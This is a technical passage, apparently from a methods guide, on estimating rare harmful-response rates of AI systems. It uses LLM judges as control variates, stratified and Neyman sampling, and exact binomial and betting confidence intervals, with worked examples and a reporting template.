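The judge removes about 80% of the variance when 10% of responses are harmful, but only 7% when 0.1% are. To see why, consider a yes-or-no judge and 0/1 labels. The ratio Cov(h, g)/Var(g) is then the harm rate among flagged responses minus the harm rate among unflagged ones. Similarly, Cov(h, g)/Var(h) is the flag rate among harmful responses minus the flag rate among harmless ones. Multiplying the two ratios gives

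ρ² = (harm rate if flagged − harm rate if unflagged) × (flag rate if harmful − flag rate if harmless)

The first factor is 0.909 − 0.011 = 0.898 when 10% of responses are harmful, and 0.083 − 0.0001 = 0.083 when 0.1% are. The second factor is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 regardless of how common harm is. The table assumes a very large number of unlabelled responses.

| Harm rate | Flags that are correct | Variance removed with the best β | Variance with β = 1, compared with plain sampling |
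|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 80% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 91% | 80% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 48% | 42% | 1.09 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 7% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 99 |

When the harm rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the number of correct flags falls a hundredfold, while the number of false alarms rises slightly. In the chat service, 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms. If a labelled sample contains more flags than expected, most of the extra ones are probably false alarms too, so they are only weak evidence of how many harmful responses it contains.

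The cost of the judge reduces the saving further. At $2 per label and 1 cent per judge call, the cheapest way to reach a 10% relative standard error in the chat service is to label about 94,400 responses and run the judge on those and another 283,000. This costs about $192,600, compared with $199,800 for plain sampling. On the provocative prompts, the same relative precision costs about $470 instead of $1,800.

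Stratifying by the flag with proportional allocation gives the same 7% reduction. Both methods remove the error caused by having too many or too few flagged responses in the sample. Neyman allocation's six-fold gain comes from labeling flagged responses at a higher rate than unflagged ones, which neither method does.

Unlike Neyman allocation, a control variate gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching more harm. In the chat service, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise ρ² from 0.07 to 0.43, while catching every harmful response would raise it only to 0.09.

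A judge's accuracy on a balanced test set hides this problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, therefore reports the share of correct flags at a harm rate of 8%. This is roughly the share of malicious queries in real deployments, though the paper notes that models may misbehave at a different rate. At this harm rate, about 89% of the example judge's flags would be correct, compared with 8% of its flags in the chat service.

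### What each kind of control variate can predict

A judge that reads the response can predict some of the variance between prompts and some of the output randomness. But it needs a response to every unlabelled prompt, and for a new model, generating and judging each response costs 2 cents.

A predictor that reads only the prompt can remove only the variance between prompts, which the evaluator can measure with the repeat test. But it needs no new responses, so the evaluator can run it on millions of logged prompts, which makes N almost unlimited.

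An earlier or smaller model can serve as a control variate if it answers the same prompts. Its random choices are independent of the new model's, so it too can predict only the variance between prompts, and a single response predicts this poorly. Let r be the share of variance that comes from prompts, and suppose the two models have identical harm functions. The correlation between their scores is then r, so one old response per prompt removes a share r² of the variance. Averaging m old responses per prompt removes

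r²/(r + (1 − r)/m)

With r = 0.3, one response removes 9% of the variance and ten remove 24%. The gain is smaller if the models tend to fail on different prompts. But a developer who labelled the earlier model's responses last year can reuse those labels at no cost, as long as the new labels cover a random subset of the same prompts.

An evaluator can also combine several control variates into a single prediction of the harm score. The share of variance removed is then the squared correlation between this prediction and the label. PPI can also use a different coefficient in each stratum, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, by Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, proposes.

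### Simulators in vehicle testing

For a self-driving car, the label is the outcome of a real drive and the control variate is the outcome of the same drive in a simulator. The simulator can predict differences between driving scenes. If it reproduces what happened on the road, it can also predict part of the variation within a scene.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The study used 138 real drives through intersections, each paired with a simulated version, and 781 additional simulated drives. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the control variate reduced the variance of the estimated average by 83%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 real drives. The correlation was 0.995, so the reduction was limited mainly by the number of simulations, which capped it at N/(n + N) = 781/919,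 or 85%. Across two measures and two types of road, the reduction ranged from 70% to 83%.

The gains were smaller when they used a low-compute simulation to predict the result of a high-compute one. Other road users followed fixed paths in the low-compute simulation but reacted to the car in the high-compute one. With 565 scenes run in both and 1,320 additional low-compute simulations, the variance fell by up to 22%. Training a small neural network to predict the high-compute result from the low-compute simulation's measurements and features of the scene increased this reduction to 35%.

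A simulator can also be nearly useless as a control variate. For a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 real tests to train a predictor, which raised the correlation to 0.62. Because those 50 tests could no longer be included in the average, the variance fell by only 6%.

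Distances and speed errors vary on every run, but crashes are rare, so the base-rate effect applies to crashes. A simulator has to reproduce the few drives that end in a crash without adding many false crashes. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applies control variates to crash rates in simulated traffic. This traffic produces dangerous encounters more often than normal, and weights correct for the difference. The adjusted results converged to the same crash rate as the unadjusted ones and fell in a much narrower range.

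Luo and colleagues assume that both the real and the simulated drives are random samples of the conditions in which the car will operate. They warn that companies often break this assumption by collecting the most interesting or dangerous scenes.

### Measured savings on language models

Savings on language tasks have been modest. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. They used the automatic metrics of the time as control variates. Most of these metrics count the words that a text shares with a reference answer. They reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%, because they ranked whole systems fairly well but predicted the quality of a single answer poorly. For one system, the correlation with human judgment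 was 0.31, so the metric could remove less than 10% of the variance (0.31² ≈ 0.096).

They also found that disagreement between human raters limits the gain. Let σ_f² be the variance of the average human verdict across responses, and σ_a² the variance caused by raters disagreeing about the same response. If ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average verdict, the variance of the estimate is

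(1/n)[σ_f²(1 − ρ²) + σ_a²]

No automatic metric can remove σ_a². In four of the six tasks, σ_a² and σ_f² were about equal, so even a perfect metric would only have halved the number of human judgments needed. Asking people to correct a summary instead of rating it reduced the ratio of σ_a² to σ_f² by nearly a factor of three. A clearer rubric for reviewers can therefore help as much as a better automatic judge, though changing the task may also change what the labels measure.

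Language-model judges did only a little better before fine-tuning. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. Off-the-shelf judges reduced the number of human labels needed by 6% to 12%, and GPT-4 was about as useful as a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning judges on human preferences between other chatbots raised the savings to between 11% and 25%. The squared correlation predicted the savings almost exactly, so an evaluator can use a small pilot to decide whether a judge is worth running.

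The same method can reduce the cost of using an AI judge. Zhou and colleagues treated GPT-4's verdicts as the labels, used a model with 2 billion parameters as the control variate, and needed 15% to 23% fewer GPT-4 calls.

**The factor-of-two limit.** Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that is no better at its task than the evaluated model can save at most half the labels. More precisely, the limit applies when judge and label disagree at least as often as the model fails. The formula for ρ² shows why, for any judge that flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones:

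1. The judge's mistakes are the harmful responses it misses plus its false alarms. Under the condition, these are at least as numerous as all harmful responses.
2. Every harmful response is either missed or caught. The false alarms must therefore be at least as numerous as the harmful responses it catches.
3. At most half of the flags are then correct, so the first factor in the formula is at most ½. The second factor is at most 1, so ρ² is at most ½.

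In the chat service, the judge mislabels 1.009% of responses and the model fails on 0.1%, so the limit applies. To save more than half the labels, a judge would have to make fewer than one mistake per 1,000 responses. On the provocative prompts, the judge mislabels 1.9% of responses and the model fails on 10%, so the limit doesn't apply and the judge can save up to 80% of the labels.

High agreement with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that never flags anything agrees with 99.9% of the chat service's labels, more than the example judge does, but it removes none of the variance.

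Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. The best possible saving stayed below half, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently improved the results, and the saving then also slightly exceeded half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

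Current judges make fewer mistakes than these older ones. But the limit depends on the judge's error rate relative to the evaluated model's failure rate, and a safer model fails less often. A judge can still do much better than the limit if recognising a harmful answer is much easier than avoiding one, or if the developer has enough labelled data to train a specialised judge.

### Fitting and correcting on the same labels

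The best coefficient depends on the covariance between judge and label, which the evaluator usually has to estimate from labels. Using the same labels to calculate the average biases the estimate slightly. Mani and colleagues derive the exact bias when the judge's average and variance are known from a very large unlabelled sample. For the chat service, their formula gives a bias of about −0.081/n, where n is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, the estimate would be 8% too low on average, though the random error would be far larger. With 100,000 labels, the bias would be less than 0.1%.

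Reusing labels also makes the reported uncertainty too small. The usual calculation treats the estimated β as if it were the true best value, so the reported variance is never higher than that of plain sampling, even when the real variance is higher. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

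Cross-fitting removes this bias. The evaluator splits the labels into two halves, estimates β on each half, uses it to correct the average of the other half, and averages the two results. The error in β still adds variance, however. For normally distributed scores, cross-fitting beats plain sampling only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), or about 0.14 with 100 labels. Rare harm requires many more labels. By the paper's exact formula, the judge in the chat service would start to help only at about 2,400 labels. An evaluator with fewer labels can use β from an earlier evaluation, since any coefficient chosen without the current labels leaves the estimate unbiased.

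Training the judge on the labels used for the correction can bias the estimate much more than estimating one coefficient from them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a judge until it reproduces all 1,000 labels exactly, but it still flags 1% of other harmless responses. The correction is then zero, and with β = 1 the estimate equals the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled responses, which is about ten times the true harm rate. Trying many judge prompts and keeping the one that agrees best with the labels causes a milder form of the same problem. Luo and colleagues avoid it by training the predictor and estimating the average on separate data.

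### When the judge changes

The judge's bias cancels only if the same judge scores both sets of responses. Suppose the provider updates the judge after it has scored the labelled responses but before it scores the unlabelled ones, and the new version flags 1.5% of harmless responses instead of 1%. The chat service's estimate then rises from 0.10% to 0.14%, even with the small coefficient of 0.083. Extra labels or judge calls would not remove this error. The evaluator should keep the same judge version and instructions throughout, and rescore every response if either changes.

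Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled responses and regularly rescoring them with the current judge. Because the responses and labels stay the same, a lasting change in the scores must come from the judge. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated monitoring runs and never attributed it to the evaluated system. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test as each new score arrives, but this raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

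A fixed set cannot show how well an unchanged judge grades a new system. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can differ greatly between models, so the evaluator needs new labels for each one. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this problem for judges trained on older models' responses in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Fisch and colleagues add that automatic graders can become much less reliable when developers optimise a model to score well on them. New labels would still keep the estimate unbiased, but the evaluator would need more of them to reach the same precision.

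### When the labels are wrong

The correction moves the estimate towards the average label, so any systematic error in the labels stays in the result. When harm is rare, even a small labelling error can distort the estimate substantially. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful, the chat service's estimated harm rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The confidence interval would not reveal this, because it measures only sampling error.

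Reference data can contain far more mistakes than this. Chaganty and colleagues had people check the reference answers in MS MARCO, a widely used question-answering dataset, and the checkers accepted only 73.5% of them. The researchers then inspected 30 of the rejected answers and agreed that about 95% were wrong.

Some "ground truth" labels also come from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge on 54 software projects. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated to those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. If the labelling model and the judge make the same mistakes, the correction can't detect them. Human reviewers can introduce a similar error if they see the judge's verdict before giving their own, so the evaluator should hide it from them. A second, more careful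 review of a random subset of the labels can show how often the reviewers are wrong.

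## Combining both methods and reporting an interval

An evaluator can use a judge's scores to form strata before labelling, then use the same scores to correct the average label within each stratum. The gains from these two steps usually overlap, so combining them is often little better than stratifying alone.

### The combined estimate

Suppose stratum k makes up a share Wₖ of traffic. The evaluator has nₖ responses from it with both a label h and a judge score g, and Nₖ others with only a judge score. Let Ḡₖ be the judge's average score on those others. The combined estimate is

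μ̂ = Σₖ Wₖ [ βₖḠₖ + (1/nₖ) Σⱼ (hₖⱼ − βₖgₖⱼ) ]

The first term in the brackets is the judge's average score, scaled by the stratum's own coefficient βₖ. The second is the average difference between the labels and the scaled scores. The estimate is unbiased for any coefficients chosen without the current labels. Setting all the coefficients to zero gives the ordinary stratified estimate, and using a single stratum gives PPI.

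The samples from different strata are independent, so their variances add:

Var(μ̂) = Σₖ Wₖ² [ Varₖ(h − βₖg)/nₖ + βₖ²·Varₖ(g)/Nₖ ]

With the best coefficient in every stratum, this becomes

Σₖ (Wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ) · (1 − ρₖ²·Nₖ/(nₖ + Nₖ))

Here ρₖ is the correlation between judge score and label within stratum k. It can be close to zero even when the correlation across all traffic is high, because the strata may already separate the high scores from the low ones. Neyman allocation still applies, with the standard deviation of h − βₖg in place of σₖ.

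### Comparison with SCV

The formula has the same structure as Kunsch's stratified control variates, but every part is different.

| Part | SCV on a smooth function | Combined estimate for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Equal cells of a grid | Groups based on judge score, topic or embedding cluster |
| Weights | Equal and known exactly | Traffic shares, estimated from logs |
| Control variate | A polynomial fitted in each cell | A judge, usually trained on other data |
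| Average of the control variate | Calculated exactly | Estimated from many judge calls |
| Sample per stratum | The same in every cell | Larger where labels are harder to predict |
| Typical error | n^(−1/2−s/d) | n^(−1/2) |

SCV gets its faster rate because its cells become smaller as the budget grows, which shrinks the remainders. A judge's mistakes do not shrink when the evaluator buys more labels, so if the standard deviation of h − βg is 0.03 with 1,000 labels, it is still 0.03 with 100,000. The developer could retrain the judge as labels accumulate, but no smoothness condition guarantees how quickly it would improve.

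SCV increases the number of strata in proportion to its budget, whereas the large-sample theory of Fisch and colleagues for the combined estimate requires the number of strata to stay fixed as the number of labels grows.

No published work appears to apply SCV itself to an AI system. The methods that evaluators have tested combine strata with a judge, and are expected to reduce the error but not to make it shrink faster as the sample grows.

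### When the correction adds nothing

In the chat service, every flagged response has a judge score of 1 and every unflagged response has a score of 0, so within each stratum the judge's average score is the same for labelled and unlabelled responses. The correction is therefore zero for any coefficient, and the combined estimate equals the stratified one.

A graded score can still vary within these strata. Suppose the judge gives a borderline score to 1% of the unflagged responses, and these contain half of the harm it misses. Only about 1 in 200 borderline responses is harmful, so using the borderline score as a control variate would remove only 0.25% of the unflagged stratum's variance. Making the borderline responses a third stratum and using Neyman allocation would instead reduce the variance of the whole estimate by 32%. When harm is rare, extra detail in the scores helps much more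 in choosing which responses to label than in correcting the average afterwards.

### Tests of the combined estimate

In 2024, Fisch and colleagues tested the combined estimate under the name stratified PPI. They used three datasets with human ratings:

- 2,727 machine-written summaries, which raters had checked for claims that the source document did not support
- 1,000 answers from a system that cites its sources, plus further answers with only a judge score
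- 16,743 galaxy images, from which they estimated the share of spiral galaxies

The researchers divided each dataset into ten strata by judge score and repeated every experiment 1,000 times with different random subsets of the labels. They compared the widths of 95% intervals from stratified PPI, unstratified PPI and the labels alone. Unstratified PPI made the intervals about 10% narrower than labels alone on the summaries, 20% on the answers and 25% on the galaxies. At best, stratified PPI made them about 20%, 30% and 35% narrower. On the summaries, stratified PPI with 300 ratings gave about the same width as 600 ratings alone.

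Neither baseline used strata, so these results do not show how much the correction contributed. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the gains from strata and from the correction separately. They used three datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, each scored by two judges, and 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. Each time, they revealed the labels of a quarter of the items and compared the estimate with the average of all the labels.

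Most of the gain came from the strata. Without score strata, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one question-answering system. With ten strata per group, even the best possible linear correction, which assumes perfectly known coefficients, reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. With a separate coefficient estimated from the labels in each stratum, the correction increased the error on the preference data by 3% to 9%. Without score strata, the same kind of correction had reduced it by 5% to 38%.

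Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with five to ten score strata, proportional sampling and no correction. This is good advice for common outcomes, such as a preference between two answers, but not for harm as rare as the chat service's, where most of the gain comes from Neyman allocation.

Unequal allocation had larger effects in their tests, both good and bad. They based the allocation on the judge's confidence, which reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, 23% of the answers in the judge's top stratum were wrong, but the judge rated them almost certain to be correct, so the allocation rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5.

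Mozer and colleagues tested stratified sampling on two sets of essays. The first held 5,294 essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. Using only human scores for 1,588 essays gave a standard error of 0.050 for the programme's estimated effect. Adding ChatGPT's scores reduced it to 0.047, and also sampling equally from quartiles of those scores reduced it to 0.043. The 95% interval narrowed from 0.22–0.41 to 0.26–0.42, and both intervals contained 0.33, the effect calculated from the full set of human scores. Neyman allocation, even with the true variances, reduced the standard error only to 0.042.

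The study used human scores for 7,798 of the 25,996 school essays in its second dataset. Dividing the essays into eight strata by ChatGPT's score and essay length cut the variance by about a quarter compared with the same correction under plain sampling. In simulations, the intervals reached their stated coverage, the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value.

Some of this gain comes from the fixed coefficient of 1 that Mozer and colleagues used. ChatGPT's scores were too high, especially for the essays it scored highest, so a smaller coefficient would have corrected part of the problem without strata. In the first dataset, the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and human scores was 0.61. The best single coefficient should therefore remove about 37% (0.61²) of the variance that comes from leaving essays unscored by humans, which is almost exactly the share that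 the quartile strata removed.

### Choosing responses one at a time

Strata give every response in a group the same chance of a label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead give each response its own chance πᵢ. With N judged responses, and ξᵢ equal to 1 if response i gets a label and 0 otherwise, their estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ gᵢ + (hᵢ − gᵢ)·ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

If a labeled response had a 1-in-50 chance of being labeled, the judge's error on it counts 50 times, which keeps the estimate unbiased. If every response has the same chance of being labeled, the estimate is the PPI estimate with a coefficient of 1. On data from opinion research, the census and protein science, Zrnic and Candès report that the method can use over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

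Their sampling rule works badly for rare harm. It makes πᵢ proportional to the expected size of the judge's error, which for yes-or-no labels is proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of harm. In the chat service, the rule would put 90% of the labels on flagged responses even if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the harm is there. The variance would then be the same as with plain sampling. The variance depends on the average of (h − g)²/π, which is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. Using this square root would put 23% of the labels on flagged responses and restore the six-fold gain.

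Evaluators have several ways to set these chances. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) asks a language model to state its confidence in words and trains a second model to predict errors from the answers. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) optimises the labelling rate instead of fixing the number of labels. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), Brawand, Peterson and colleagues choose for each item between several predictors with different costs. Their intervals could be narrower than those from any single predictor, but the gain varied with the costs and the budget. An evaluator with a cheap classifier and an expensive judge faces the same choice.

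However, active sampling often fails to improve on simple strata. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues on 19 question-answering systems, one version of active sampling had a lower error than ten strata with proportional sampling on 7 systems, and another version did so on only 4. The second version also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs.

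### Tests on safety data

In a 2026 test on safety labels, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimated how often Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot, gave unsafe answers in the SafeRLHF dataset, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The method divides the answers into strata by the judge's confidence. Within each stratum, it estimates the failure rate jointly with the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, and limits the judge's two rates to a range that is plausible given the labels.

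With few labels, the mean squared error was more than 30% below that of the strongest baseline, and the baselines included PPI and stratified PPI. On a dataset of toxic online comments, where the task was to estimate a classifier's error rate, the reduction was up to 23%. Without strata, the method gained only about 9% on either dataset.

If the limits on the judge's error rates are wrong, the estimate stays biased no matter how many labels the evaluator collects. The paper shows that a small mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate (1 − μ)/μ times as much as an equal mistake in the detection rate, or 999 times as much for the chat service. A developer who needs a defensible interval for rare harm should therefore prefer an unbiased estimate, even if its variance is somewhat higher.

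### An interval from 10,000 labels

Suppose the evaluator of the chat service can collect 10,000 labels. Plain sampling would give a standard error of 32% of the true rate. Neyman allocation assigns 2,317 labels to flagged responses and 7,683 to unflagged ones, which reduces the standard error to 13%. Finding enough flagged responses takes about 213,000 judge calls. Estimating the flagged share from those calls adds very little error, so the calculations below treat the share as known.

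The evaluator can expect about 191 harmful responses in the flagged sample and 0.78 in the unflagged sample, which has a 46% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the usual normal interval fails as it does after a pilot that finds no harm, because the estimated variance of the unflagged stratum is zero. The evaluator would then report a rate of 0.090% with an interval from 0.078% to 0.102%, which doesn't account for any harm that the judge misses.

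When the unflagged sample contains no harm, the normal interval includes the true rate of 0.100% only about 62% of the time. Across all samples, its coverage is about 82% instead of 95%.

An exact binomial limit avoids this problem. If the harm rate in a stratum is r, the chance that n labels contain no harm is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

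For 7,683 labels, the limit is 0.039% of unflagged responses, which is about the same share of all traffic. Missed harm could therefore add more than 40% to the reported rate.

To get an interval for the total, the evaluator can calculate an exact 97.5% interval for each stratum. Each interval misses the true value at most 2.5% of the time, so both are correct at once at least 95% of the time. The intervals are 0.076% to 0.105% of traffic for harmful flagged responses and 0 to 0.056% for harmful unflagged ones. Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives an interval from 0.076% to 0.161% for the total.

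The upper limit is almost three times as far from the estimate as we would expect from a standard error of 13%. The exact interval is still about 38% narrower than with plain sampling, where 10 harmful responses in 10,000 labels would give an interval from 0.048% to 0.184%. From the standard errors alone, we would expect it to be 59% narrower.

A weaker judge would leave more harm in the unflagged stratum. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 596 model responses. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, but three small general-purpose language models caught only 65%, 17% and 6%. If the chat service's judge caught 65% of harm and still flagged 1% of harmless responses, Neyman allocation would reduce the variance by a factor of 2.2 instead of six. If the judge caught 6%, Neyman allocation would reduce the variance by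 only 2%.

Intervals can also miss the true value too often when failures are common. Liu, Zou and colleagues used a small pilot to allocate the remaining labels, with 250 labels per question-answering system. One of their estimators was unbiased and had an unbiased estimate of its variance, yet its 95% intervals covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The variance estimate was usually too low, with a median of only 55% to 75% of the true variance, but a few very large values raised its average to the correct level. In the chat service, the estimated variance is less than a quarter of the true variance whenever the unflagged sample contains no harm.

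Averaging the pilot labels with the later ones lowered coverage to between 75% and 91%, because the pilot's results had influenced how many more labels each stratum got. Coverage was between 94% and 95% when the allocation depended only on the judge's scores.

### Other intervals

The exact binomial method works only for 0/1 scores and a sample size chosen in advance. It does not apply to a severity scale, or to the remainders h − βg when the judge gives graded scores. Three other methods cover these cases, as long as the scores have a known minimum and maximum.

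For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the 95% upper limit at the sample average plus √(ln(20)/(2n)). For a given sample size, this margin depends only on the range of the scores, so it is the same for rare and common harm. This matters less in SCV, where the range shrinks as the cells get smaller. But in an AI evaluation, a single harmful response that the judge misses leaves a remainder close to 1, so the range stays wide even if the judge is otherwise accurate.

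**Empirical Bernstein.** This method also uses the sample variance V. A common form of the 95% upper limit is the sample average plus

√(2V·ln(40)/n) + 7·ln(40)/(3(n − 1))

The first term is small when harm is rare. The second term allows for the chance that the sample variance is below the true variance, and it remains even when V is zero.

To test whether the harm rate could be as high as m, an evaluator can start with an imaginary $1 and bet, before seeing each label, that the response is harmless. The odds are fair if the harm rate is exactly m. If the true rate is m or higher, the evaluator cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who does reach $20 can therefore reject m with 95% confidence. The upper limit is the lowest rate the evaluator can reject this way.

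The limit depends on how much the evaluator stakes on each bet. Staking everything each time gives the same limit as the exact binomial method if all the responses are harmless, but a single harmful response loses all the money. Staking half gives a higher limit but leaves money to keep betting after an occasional harmful response. The evaluator can vary the stake as labels arrive, provided each stake is set before its label is known.

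The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits for the harm in the chat service's unflagged stratum, as a share of all traffic. The true value is 0.010%.

| Method | No harm in 7,683 labels | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.034% |
| Exact binomial | 0.039% | 0.061% |
| Betting, with half staked each time | 0.077% | 0.095% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.111% | 0.159% |
| Hoeffding | 1.38% | 1.39% |

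For 0/1 labels and a fixed sample, the exact binomial method is the best choice here. The betting method is useful for graded scores, or when the evaluator wants to check results as they arrive, because its guarantee holds however often they look. With the other methods in the table, stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the stated confidence level wrong. Hoeffding's limit is valid but too loose to be useful for harm this rare.

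### What to report

Readers cannot judge an estimate from its average and standard error alone. A report should state:

- the unit, the source and dates of the inputs, the severity scale and who supplied the labels
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and how the evaluator formed the strata
- each stratum's share of traffic, the number of judge calls behind that share, the number of labels and the number of harmful responses found
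- any correction coefficients, and which data the evaluator used to choose them
- the total number of labels, including any pilot, and whether early results affected the allocation or the decision to stop
- the interval method, its confidence level and whether it is one-sided or two-sided
- errors that the interval leaves out, such as mistakes by reviewers

If the report compares two models, it also needs an interval for the difference between them. The variance of this difference is

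Var(μ̂_A) + Var(μ̂_B) − 2·Cov(μ̂_A, μ̂_B)

Labelling both models' responses to the same prompts usually makes the two estimates positively correlated, which makes the estimated difference between the models more precise. An allocation of labels that improves most of the individual estimates can still make the comparison worse. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that allocating labels by the judge's confidence lowered the error of the estimates for most of the question-answering systems but reduced the chance of picking the best system from 99.1% to 97.2%.

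For the chat service, a short report could read: "An estimated 0.090% of responses in November were harmful (95% interval: 0.076% to 0.161%). The judge flagged 1.09% of 213,000 responses. Reviewers found 191 harmful responses among 2,317 flagged ones and none among 7,683 unflagged. The allocation was fixed in advance. The interval combines exact binomial limits for the two groups and does not account for reviewers' mistakes."

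## Estimating very rare failures

Strata and control variates only help when the labelled sample contains some failures. Suppose the developer improves the chat service until 1 response in 100,000 is harmful, while the judge stays the same. For a standard error of 1 in a million, or 10% of the rate, plain sampling takes 10 million labels. Using the flag as a control variate removes less than 0.1% of the variance. Neyman allocation still reduces the variance six-fold, but the evaluator would need 1.7 million labels, costing $3.4 million, and about 39 million judge calls to find enough flagged responses.

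With 10,000 labels, an evaluator using Neyman allocation would find about two harmful responses in the flagged stratum and almost certainly none in the unflagged one. The upper limit for missed harm would still be 0.039% of responses, now 39 times the true total. An evaluator who expects only a few failures in the whole labelled sample should consider changing how the inputs or responses are generated to make failures common.

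### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q, called the proposal, that produces failures more often than real traffic does. It then weights each harm score to undo the distortion:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

If Q produces a prompt 50 times as often as real traffic, a failure on that prompt counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every input that can cause a failure.

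For 0/1 scores, the variance is

(1/n) [ Σ P(x)²H(x)/Q(x) − μ² ]

where the sum runs over all inputs. If every input either always fails or never fails, the ideal proposal draws only failing inputs, in proportion to their traffic: Q(x) = P(x)H(x)/μ. Every weight then equals μ, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because it requires knowing μ and every failing input, but it shows what a good proposal should resemble.

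Kim and colleagues give the same formula for systems with random outputs, but the best proposal for choosing inputs in that case is proportional to P(x)√H(x), for the same reason that Neyman allocation uses a square root. The difference is small in their study because majority voting pushes H(x) towards 0 or 1.

Computing the weights requires the probability of each input under real traffic. In a log of N prompts, each entry has probability 1/N. Prompts that testers write have no known probability, so an evaluator cannot weight them.

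A proposal that makes some failing inputs much rarer than they are in traffic gives those inputs enormous weights. Defensive mixing limits the damage by drawing a share λ of the inputs from real traffic:

Q̃(x) = (1 − λ)Q(x) + λP(x)

No weight can then exceed 1/λ. However bad the proposal is, the variance is at most about ten times that of plain sampling with λ = 0.1, and about twice with λ = 0.5. But a larger λ wastes more samples when the proposal is good.

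### Learning a proposal from failures

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from the failures it finds. Kim and colleagues applied it to their templates of school mathematics problems. All combinations of names and numbers are equally likely under P, and Q starts out the same as P. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw N problems from the current proposal and grade the model's answers.
2. Keep the failures and weight each one by P/Q.
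3. For each parameter, calculate what share of the weighted failures has each value.
4. Move the proposal's probabilities one tenth of the way towards these shares.
5. After ten rounds, add defensive mixing and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

Suppose that one value of a parameter appears in 5% of problems but in 82% of failures. Its probability under the proposal rises to 12.7% after one round and to about 55% after ten. These small steps keep a few chance failures from changing the proposal too much. But the proposal chooses each parameter independently, so it works less well when failures require a particular combination of values.

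The study covered nine templates and three models, with majority votes over 4 to 24 answers. The table shows how many times fewer problems the method needed than plain sampling for an equally narrow 99% interval, with λ = 0.1.

| Model and template | Fewest votes | Most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.7 | 16.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, template 8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
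| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The 156-fold gain is an outlier, since no other pair of model and template gained more than about 17-fold. The median gain was 4.6 with the most votes and 2.0 with the fewest. The method did slightly worse than plain sampling in a few settings, where the lowest gain was 0.95. Raising λ to 0.5 cut the largest gain from 156 to 83.

These gains are probably higher than an evaluator would get in practice. Kim and colleagues chose the best sample sizes after the fact, and reported only settings in which 98% to 100% of the intervals contained the true rate. They could check this because they had calculated the true rate from a billion resampled answers. They also drew from a cache of only 16 to 40 answers per problem, so a rare mistake missing from the cache could never appear.

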